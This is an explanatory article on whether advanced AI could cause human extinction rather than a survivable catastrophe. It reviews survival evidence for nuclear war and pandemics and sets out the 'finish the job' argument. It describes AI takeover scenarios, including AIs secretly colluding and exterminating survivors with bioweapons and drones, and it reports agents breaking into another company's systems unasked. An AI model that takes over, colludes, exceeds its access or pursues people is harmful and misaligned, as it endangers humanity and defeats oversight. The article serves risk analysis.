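# Why advanced AI might be an existential risk and not only a catastrophic one: the "finish the job" argument

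## Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A severe pandemic or a nuclear war could kill billions of people, but either would probably leave some alive, and the survivors could rebuild. Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers nevertheless say that AI could kill everyone. This claim needs an explanation of why AI would be different from those other disasters.

The "finish the job" argument gives one reason why advanced AI might be an existential risk and not only a catastrophic one. A virus or a nuclear winter eventually fades, regardless of who is left, but an AI at or above the human level could keep acting against the survivors of a first disaster, or hold the land, energy and industry they would need to recover. An AI with both the power and a reason to do so could therefore turn a disaster that humanity would otherwise outlast into an existential catastrophe.

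### What the terms mean

People use "the end of the world" to mean several different events. A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious harm worldwide, for instance by killing a tenth of humanity or more, whether or not humanity later recovers. *Human extinction* is the death of every human, though some forecasting studies also count any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

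Extinction is the end of the species, which is different from a very large death toll. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive, about 83 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. It would be the worst event in human history, but humanity would not be extinct. If instead everyone became infertile tomorrow, nobody would die earlier than they otherwise would, but the species would be gone in a little over a century.

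The idea of an *existential catastrophe* comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by their scope and their intensity. The scope of a risk is the group it endangers: one person, a locality, or the whole of humanity. Its intensity is either "endurable", which means that the group can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", which means that the group dies out or suffers damage it can never undo. An existential risk is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's wording, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". (The risk is the chance of such an outcome; the catastrophe is the outcome itself.)

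Some dreadful events fall outside this definition because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from them. Bostrom's examples of these endurable global risks include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. He calls both extremely horrible and adds that either could be terminal for a persecuted people.

About ten years later, in a paper that circulated in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013, Bostrom revised the wording. An existential risk now threatened either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the lasting and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because the catastrophe would be to die out early. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever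 anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) distinguished three kinds of existential catastrophe by the future in which humanity ends up stuck. In extinction, there are no people. In unrecoverable collapse, there are people but no civilisation. In unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form with no way out. Ord's general definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", is shorter than either of Bostrom's. The research group Convergence Analysis compared this wording with several alternatives and recommended keeping it.

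So an existential catastrophe need not kill many people. One of Greaves's examples is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live afterwards live badly. On its first day, this regime might look identical to Bostrom's ten-year Reich, which might even kill more people. But only the permanent regime is an existential catastrophe, because it rules out a better future.

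Greaves also points out an awkward consequence of this. If the label depends on how the future actually goes, people who had just lived through such a takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

Bostrom and Ord both define "humanity" broadly enough to include our successors, so neither would count it as a loss in itself if people gradually evolved or altered themselves into a different species. Greaves goes further and allows that even the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the AI were intelligent and sentient (capable of experiences that matter to it). Human extinction without such successors is the clearest case of an existential catastrophe.

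Philosophers commonly use extinction as a yardstick. Greaves suggests counting as existential any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which she notes some ethical theories dispute. She thinks even people who hold those theories will probably want a word for outcomes such as a permanent global tyranny.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and takeover

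*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly everything a skilled human can do with a computer, including writing software, designing experiments, running a company by e-mail, and hiring people for physical work. Unlike a human expert, a trained AI is a set of files, so anyone with enough hardware can run thousands of copies of it. Companies already use AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), some businesses had agents contacting suppliers and negotiating contracts that year, though the agents still made errors.

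*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including science and strategy. The route researchers discuss most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes this as a research goal at OpenAI and Anthropic, not an inevitability.

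A *misaligned AI* has goals that differ from what its makers, or humanity, would want. It can do harm without hating anyone. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Real cases so far have been far smaller in scale. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pursuing a goal from a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

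An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. A takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless would count as disempowerment and, on Ord's definition, very likely as an existential catastrophe.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides experts' fears into two broad groups, that humans will turn powerful AI into a weapon and that they will lose control of it. The finish-the-job argument mostly concerns loss of control. If a terrorist releases a virus that an AI helped design, the result is still a pandemic, and the chance that some people survive depends on the virus, unless an AI keeps acting after the virus has spread.

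### How the distinction became a public matter

On 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

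The sentence pairs AI with pandemics and nuclear war but uses the word "extinction" only for AI. It doesn't explain the difference or how extinction might happen. The comparison seems to have been more about priorities than mechanisms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, observed that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries had cooperated on the risk of nuclear war. He wanted the same level of effort for AI. These remarks don't explain why AI would kill more people than a nuclear war.

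The question reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means giving AI the goals that people intend), publicly agreed. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade (post reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

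As the story spread, reports often left out two qualifications. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* made clear that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not an official Anthropic figure. According to the Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he also said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Reports also confused the dates. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036, but the summary at the head of the L.A. Times article attached the 10 per cent to "this decade".

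Colleagues and rivals took sides within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Others suspected it was marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Big Technology gave a good reply to that suspicion, which was that the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, and a company would not want those before a share sale.

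Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made a different claim, though newspapers grouped it with the others. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he predicts that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and adds that in that case "most people could die". Permanent loss of control is disempowerment, and so probably an existential catastrophe. The deaths of most people would be a global catastrophe. Neither is extinction, and three or four billion people could survive even if "most people" died.

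The same blurring affects "P(doom)", the best-known number in the debate. The term, short for "probability of doom", began among insiders as a name for a person's best guess at the chance that AI ends in disaster. Axios notes that some people who give a figure mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios reports that Hinton gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

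The probability of existential catastrophe is not comparable with the probability of extinction. A forecaster might give a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI and think that one in four such catastrophes would kill everyone. That forecaster's probability of extinction from AI would be 5 per cent. Either figure could appear in a headline as p(doom).

Some people who warn about AI do mean extinction in the strict sense. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told CNN that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying", in an interview that appears in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He argues that machines seeking more computers without caring about people would by default make the world uninhabitable for humans. He also argues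 that the exact method hardly matters, because a superintelligence would find means that humans cannot foresee.

Critics regard that last step as an evasion. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls it "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases laws on it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the claim has too little detail for anyone to prove or disprove.

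The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that even if machines are superintelligent and want to take over the world, and even setting aside that people might unplug them, someone still has to explain how this leads to human extinction. He says he has never seen anyone who gives these warnings explain it well. A person could agree with him and still worry a good deal about AI. They could expect AI systems to take control, and even to kill a great many people in the process, but doubt that the systems would be able to reach the last survivors or have any reason to try.

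## Why most disasters would leave survivors

To end the human species, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone, in every kind of place where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or have children. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) adds that people would have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

Killing everyone would be hard because there are 8.3 billion people, and they live in deserts, rainforests, Arctic settlements and remote islands as well as cities. They also get their food in different ways, so a drought that ruins grain farmers may do little harm to people who fish. Some communities have so little contact with the rest of the world that an infection might never reach them.

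Stored food could keep people alive for a time if farming failed. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once. Its stores would last 21 to 22 months if this happened in September, just before the main harvests, and almost 70 months if it happened in December. Both figures assume strict rationing, less waste, and no grain for livestock or biofuel. Most countries store much less food per person.

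The number of people who need to survive is also small. A *minimum viable population* is the smallest group from which a species could be expected to recover. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) puts it at 100 to 1,000 people for humans. Even 1,000 people is about one in every eight million now alive.

That estimate is about genetic diversity, and it assumes a reasonable balance of men and women who live close enough together to have children. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but might still recover. Rodriguez gives the example of today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But a thousand people with enough genetic diversity could still starve in a bad winter, so considerably more would need to survive the first disaster.

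### Nuclear war

The blasts of a nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Famine could kill far more, because burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and block sunlight for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

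Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modelled the food supply after the larger war. They assumed 4,400 detonations over cities, which would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would be 16°C colder on average and receive 85 per cent less sunlight.

If countries stopped trading food and changed nothing else, there would be enough for only 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. If they rationed food, wasted less and fed people before animals, there would be enough for 51 per cent. Emergency foods such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and edible bacteria grown on natural gas would raise this to 68 per cent. With international trade as well, there would be enough for everyone.

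These are the best cases for each set of choices. The model leaves out deaths from the bombs, from fighting over food and from economic collapse, so its estimates of survivors are too high. Most of the researchers also work for ALLFED, an organisation that develops and promotes emergency foods. But even in the 15 per cent case, more than a billion people would have food, and the other effects of the war would have to kill all of them to cause extinction.

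The assumed war may be larger than a real one would be. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. In the review's assessment, a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its own example of a large war has 2,000 warheads. The biggest uncertainties include how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Some scientists expect much less soot to reach the stratosphere.

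Distance also limits the damage. In the models that Rodriguez cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C, so farming could probably continue in parts of Australia and New Zealand. She also scaled down a 1980s estimate of radioactive fallout to fit today's smaller arsenals, and found that lethal fallout might cover up to 7.5 per cent of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. Billions of people could live on that land, but most of the world's land would lie outside it.

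Damage to the ozone layer would add to the deaths for decades. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra skin cancers would kill more than 75,000 people in some scenarios, a small fraction of the number killed by the famine.

### Pandemics

A virus needs people to infect. As they die, recover or avoid one another, it has fewer chances to spread, and survivors often become immune. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and either kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

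The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. In the worst known case, epidemics killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous peoples of the Americas after European colonists arrived. If disease killed the same share of people today, about 830 million would survive.

An engineered disease could be worse, because its designers could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from earlier research. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices symptoms. Civilisation collapses in both scenarios, but the disease doesn't have to reach everyone for that to happen.

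Experts disagree about how likely such a disease is to cause extinction. Two biosecurity researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites call the chance "extremely low", while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 this century.

Mirror bacteria might escape the usual limits on a pandemic. Nobody has made them yet, but their molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, so immune systems might fail to stop them and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might not eat them. They could infect animals and plants as well as people, so they might keep spreading after most humans had died, and living somewhere remote would offer less protection. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them.

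### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

An asteroid about ten kilometres wide probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Ord thinks that a similar impact today would carry a high risk of human extinction, though other researchers expect some people to survive. Such impacts are extremely rare. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids more than one kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of any asteroid of that size hitting Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000.

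Supervolcanoes are a more frequent danger. Rivers and colleagues put the chance of an eruption at about 1 in 10,000 per year. Like a nuclear war, an eruption could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. They think their results on famine would broadly apply. The cold would probably end sooner, because volcanic particles don't rise as high as soot from burning cities.

Humans survived a very large eruption at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Scientists once thought it had nearly wiped out the species, but more recent evidence makes that unlikely. People then had no stored grain or global trade, though they also didn't depend on them.

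### Would the collapse of civilisation finish off the survivors?

A disaster could leave many people alive but destroy the systems that feed them. Rodriguez examined whether such a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the loss of nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. She considered three cases, based on a world population of 8 billion.

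| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Moderate pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Share killed at first | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Damage to infrastructure | None | Major | Extensive |
| Survivors after later deaths | Tens of millions or more | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
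| Rodriguez's view of extinction | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, four billion people would use up the remaining supplies within a year, but she expects hunger and fighting to kill many of them until the supplies could support the survivors.

These people would then have what she calls a "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. For between a year and a decade, they could live on leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. In the third case, there would be so few people that even the scarcest supplies could in theory last 50 years, although much of the food would spoil first.

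City dwellers might not learn these skills in time. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred trained and well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. But between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers. She estimates that, in the first case, more than 50 million of them would still have the land and supplies to keep going, and other survivors could learn from them or from books.

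In the third case, the survivors might also live in groups too small and scattered to sustain themselves. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were spread evenly in bands of ten, each band would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But she thinks many would meet at rivers, along roads, or while looking for supplies in cities. They might still avoid one another for fear of disease, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all do this for a generation.

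To test her conclusions, she calculated the probability that every group of survivors would die out. If there are *n* groups, and each has the same independent probability *p* of dying out, that probability is *pⁿ*. If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000.

With 80 groups of 10,000 people, each with the same 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez thinks no one should assume more than a 90 per cent chance for groups of that size, and at 90 per cent the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

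The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. A drought in Argentina doesn't make a flood in Kenya more likely, but a nuclear winter would affect both places. In the extreme case, where one cause either kills all 80 groups or spares them all, a 90 per cent chance of death for each group is also a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her calculation too optimistic.

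Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the first disaster leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people alive. This is a rough judgement. She spent one to ten hours on most of the questions, relied partly on interviews, and called the work a first step.

### Could the survivors rebuild industry?

Survivors of a disaster might never be able to rebuild, an outcome Ord calls "unrecoverable collapse". There is little research on how likely this is. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a time when their countries may not exist.

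Bostrom suggested in 2002 that survivors might be unable to regain present levels of technology because miners have already taken much of the relatively easy-to-reach coal that early industrial societies burned. But a reader who replied to Rodriguez's post pointed out that if half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much good farmland and easily reached fuel as before. Richards calculates that the remaining US natural gas reserves could supply enough bacterial food to feed the country's present population for more than five centuries.

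But those reserves are useful only to people who can still run the wells and build the factories. Richards assumes that the disaster leaves industry intact. After a nuclear war, survivors might have plenty of gas underground and no way to extract it. They couldn't rely on stored fuel for long. Rodriguez reports that petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten.

Lost knowledge is another worry, though survivors would have libraries and millions of machines to take apart. Rodriguez cites Dartnell's account of prisoners in the Second World War who built working radios from razor blades, pencils and scrap wire. But a radio is much simpler than a modern factory. Each component of a product such as a microchip may come from a different specialised plant, and losing one plant can stop production. Survivors would probably have to start again with simpler technology.

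Recovery could take a very long time, during which another disaster might strike. People farmed for roughly ten thousand years before they industrialised. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. At that rate, the risk over ten thousand years would be at most about 1 per cent.

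That figure may be too low for the survivors of a collapse, who might be few and live on damaged land. It also leaves out dangers that people create. If the survivors rebuilt industry, they could also rebuild nuclear weapons.

### Several disasters at once, or a slow decline

The case for survival is weaker if disasters combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the world much less able to deal with anything else. He also suggests that if disease ever contributed to human extinction, it would most plausibly do so alongside other causes. Rodriguez's third case combines nuclear and biological weapons, but she doesn't examine what would happen if another catastrophe later struck the survivors.

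A nuclear winter could make this more dangerous by driving people into one region. Rodriguez imagines that all the survivors live in Australia and one group attacks another with nuclear weapons, not realising that the fallout will make the continent uninhabitable. A severe natural disaster might also kill a population confined to a small area. She considers both unlikely, because people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use nuclear weapons and because she expects survivors to live in more than one part of the world.

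Climate change is one of many possible causes of a slow decline. As the climate warms, parts of it may pass tipping points, after which a change continues by itself. According to *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, six of the 16 tipping elements in a recent assessment are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, very high levels of carbon dioxide could break up low clouds and add another 8°C, though its authors stress the uncertainty. Ord thinks the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, but other researchers complain that the worst outcomes remain "dangerously unexplored".

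Falling fertility is another possible route to extinction. Some researchers worry about chemicals that disrupt hormones, and the world's population will probably begin to shrink this century even without them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is premature to treat the chemicals as an extinction threat. A slow decline would also give people a long time to respond. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year, it would take nearly 1,600 years to drop from 8.3 billion to 1,000.

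## The argument that an AI could finish the job

The finish-the-job argument rests on the idea that an AI, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, could respond to survivors. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary hazards run down or reach a limit, and they do not respond to survivors.
2. A capable AI could observe who was left, change its methods and act again.
3. After a takeover nobody could stop the AI, and it would have no need to hurry.
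4. The AI would have a reason to act against the survivors, or its other activities would destroy what they need to live.
5. So a disaster that such an AI caused would be likelier than other disasters to kill everyone.

The conclusion is only about the last stage of a disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to occur (probability *c*), it has to become global (probability *g*), and the global catastrophe has to kill everyone or prevent a long-term recovery (probability *e*). Since *g* and *e* are each the probability of a stage given the stage before it, the probability of extinction is *c* × *g* × *e*.

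The finish-the-job argument is that *e* is unusually high for AI. It gives no reason to think that an AI takeover is likely, but a high *e* can make even an unlikely catastrophe a serious extinction risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world war has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone if it does, while an AI takeover has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.01 per cent from war and 0.5 per cent from an AI takeover, which is fifty times higher even though the takeover is ten times less likely than the war.

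### Pursuit and side effects

An AI in control could track down and kill the remaining people. It could also kill them without trying to, by using up or ruining what they need to survive. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a disaster might reach everyone. It could be everywhere at once, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere, or people could carry it with them, as they carry a virus. A disaster that did neither would be extremely unlikely to reach everyone by chance, so the third way is an "agency risk", in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. Unlike a virus, that agent, whether human or machine, would be capable of "anticipation of and response to possible survival plans". If people stock a bunker, the agent can look for it. Their AI example is a system that improves unexpectedly fast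 and kills humans to stop them interfering with its goals.

They use the term "habitat risk" for a disaster that changes the environment until people can no longer live in it. Their example is an asteroid whose dust stops crops growing for many years. The side-effect version of the AI argument also fits the description.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the side effects of an AI's industry could kill even people the AI had no reason to attack. It responds to participants in a forecasting tournament who thought that an AI might leave remote peoples alone because they would pose no threat, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation. The article replies that these people would still have to live alongside the AI's industry. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and antibodies can stop a virus, but an industrial civilisation can keep growing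 until it runs short of matter or energy. Long before then, it might have covered the land with factories, overheated the planet with waste heat, or captured the sunlight that crops need.

How long this would take depends on how fast the industry grew. If it began on one ten-thousandth of the world's land, its area would have to double a little over 13 times to cover all of it. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in about a year, whereas today's economy takes about twenty. The industry would cover the land in about 13 years at the robotic rate and in more than 260 years at today's rate. These figures are only illustrative, since the industry could also expand upwards, out to sea or into space.

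The two versions also have different weaknesses. An AI that hunts people has to find them, and its reason for hunting them weakens as they become fewer and poorer. Forty people catching fish on a Pacific atoll can't build a rival AI. An AI that simply expands doesn't need to know the atoll exists, but it has to expand a very long way before everyone dies. It might also choose to build around the people who are left. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources.

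In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months building factories and solar panels around the places where humans live. When the remaining humans get in its way, it infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario covers this last step in half a sentence, although it is the step that turns the catastrophe into an extinction.

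### An illustration with 100 groups

Rodriguez calculated that many scattered groups were very unlikely to all die out if their fates were independent. The result changes if something can strike the survivors again. The numbers below are invented, only to illustrate the effect of repeated strikes.

Suppose 100 isolated groups survive a first disaster, and an AI then attacks all of them, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 groups die is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, ten groups would survive.

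Now suppose that the AI strikes the remaining groups again, with the same chance of success. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each round, so its chance of surviving both is 1 per cent. The chance that every group has been destroyed is now 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After a third round it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In general, if each strike destroys a group with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* groups have been destroyed after *k* rounds is [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]ᴺ.

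So an attacker that would almost certainly fail to kill everyone in one attempt would probably succeed in three. But this assumes that outcomes are independent across groups and across rounds, and neither assumption is realistic.

If the groups shared a weakness, one round might be enough, for the same reason that shared dangers undermine Rodriguez's calculation.

The assumption that rounds are independent is a bigger problem for the argument. A group that survived the first attack probably did so for a reason, such as a deep bunker or natural immunity, and would probably survive the same attack again. An AI that kept repeating that attack might never kill the last group. For the chance of extinction to rise as it does in the example, the AI would have to work out why each group had survived and try something else.

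People might also recover between rounds. The table shows the chance that nobody is left under several assumptions.

| | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups and rounds independent | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |
| One shared cause decides each round | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| One group is well hidden, with only a 10% chance of destruction per round | 1 in 340,000 | 7% | 25% |
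| Every surviving group splits into two before the next round | 1 in 38,000 | 15% | 69% |
| Survivors return to 100 groups before the next round | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

With one well-hidden group, the AI would need 22 rounds instead of three to have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. With full recovery, it would need about 26,000 rounds to have a 50 per cent chance.

Full recovery would be slow, however. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, and at that rate going from ten groups to a hundred would take more than a century. An AI that struck every few months would leave the survivors no time to recover. The premise that the AI need not hurry is therefore only partly true. It could take years over the task, but if it left the survivors alone for centuries, it would have to start again.

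### People can hunt people too

Some hazards other than AI also respond to survivors. Viruses evolve, though without foresight, and human killers plan. The Nazis searched for Jews across occupied Europe and changed their methods as they went. They stopped because the Allied armies defeated them. A group that wanted to kill everyone on Earth would be an agency risk in the same sense as a hostile AI.

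Such a group would face several difficulties that an AI might not. It would have to recruit people to a project that would kill their own families, and keep them loyal for years. Its members would grow old and would need food in a world whose farms they had helped to ruin. An AI could copy itself instead of recruiting. It would need electricity and spare parts instead of food, though it would have to produce these without human workers.

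These are mostly differences of degree. But humans who had killed everybody else would still have to die themselves for humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI could kill every human and survive.

A person could also supply the goals and use an AI for its skill. An AI that was very good at designing diseases or steering drones could be extremely dangerous without having any goals of its own. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals beyond those of the people who built it. This kind of disaster might become possible sooner because it requires less of the AI.

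If a person directed the AI, whether humanity went extinct would depend on what that person wanted. A dictator would presumably spare himself and some followers, so the result could be permanent tyranny but not extinction. A cult that wanted to die along with everyone else would need machines that kept searching for survivors after its last member was dead, choosing their own methods with nobody to direct them. Those survivors would face much the same danger as if no human had chosen the goal.

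To finish the job, an AI that attacked people with machines would also have to keep those machines supplied for as long as it took. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green imagine that a wrong command or a computer virus causes a large army of drones to attack people indiscriminately. People on remote islands without robots might survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. Although the drones are hostile, their attack would eventually end, as a nuclear winter would.

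Humans have deliberately wiped out at least one virus in the wild, smallpox. Health workers searched for outbreaks, vaccinated the people around each case, and changed tactics where the old ones failed. The last natural case was in 1977. A similar campaign against polio began in 1988 but still hasn't reached the last cases, partly because they are in places where health workers can't safely go. An intelligent pursuer can find the last few targets, but they may be much harder to reach than the rest.

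### Would nobody be able to stop it?

A hostile AI that still had armed opponents would give fighting them priority over hunting fishermen. The argument therefore assumes that the takeover is complete before the hunt begins, or at least before it ends. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on humanity, because gaining more power first makes success more likely. By then it has no rival, because the leading American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to replace themselves with it, a single successor that shares their goals.

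In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions the assumption that only one side would have such powers. He concludes that if the defenders also had powerful AI, killing everyone with biological weapons would be "far from the slam-dunk" that the AI 2027 scenario describes.

A serious objection to the premise that nobody could stop the AI is that, if several AIs had different goals, one of them might protect people, or at least keep the others too busy to hunt for survivors. But the objection depends on the defenders' AI being on their side. In *AI 2027*, both superpowers have advanced AI, but it doesn't help them, because the AIs find it easier to bargain with each other than to fight. Two AIs hostile to each other might also go to war, which could kill a great many people even if neither AI was trying to.

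An AI with plenty of time would also have less need to kill anyone, because it could work around people with little loss. The side-effect version is more convincing if the AI is in such a hurry that even a month's delay matters more to it than human lives. But Redwood Research points out that most forms of this impatience would make an AI less likely to take over. The argument assumes both that the AI has won and that it has time, but these don't both make extinction more likely.

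### Bunkers, islands and Mars

A refuge protects people from a passive hazard by keeping it out or by keeping them alive until it passes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* lists isolation among the qualities that make refuges more useful. Turchin and Green report that quarantine kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of influenza deaths in 1918. They also cite islands near Antarctica, where winds might keep out some of the fallout from a nuclear war, and tropical islands, where the warm sea would make a nuclear winter milder.

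The world already has many potential refuges. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reports that Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers with food for four and a half months. The crew of an American nuclear submarine, typically more than 100 people, can stay underwater for over 90 days. One private company sells shelters that it claims can support people for six months to five years. There are also more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who need no stockpiles because they already live without modern technology.

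Most of these refuges give people time, which helps much less against an AI that can wait than against a hazard that fades. Bunkers eventually run out of food, and submarines have to surface. A bunker is also a fixed target that needs air, and its plans are probably on somebody's computer. Uncontacted peoples could hold out longest, but they have no defence against drones and can't live without their forests.

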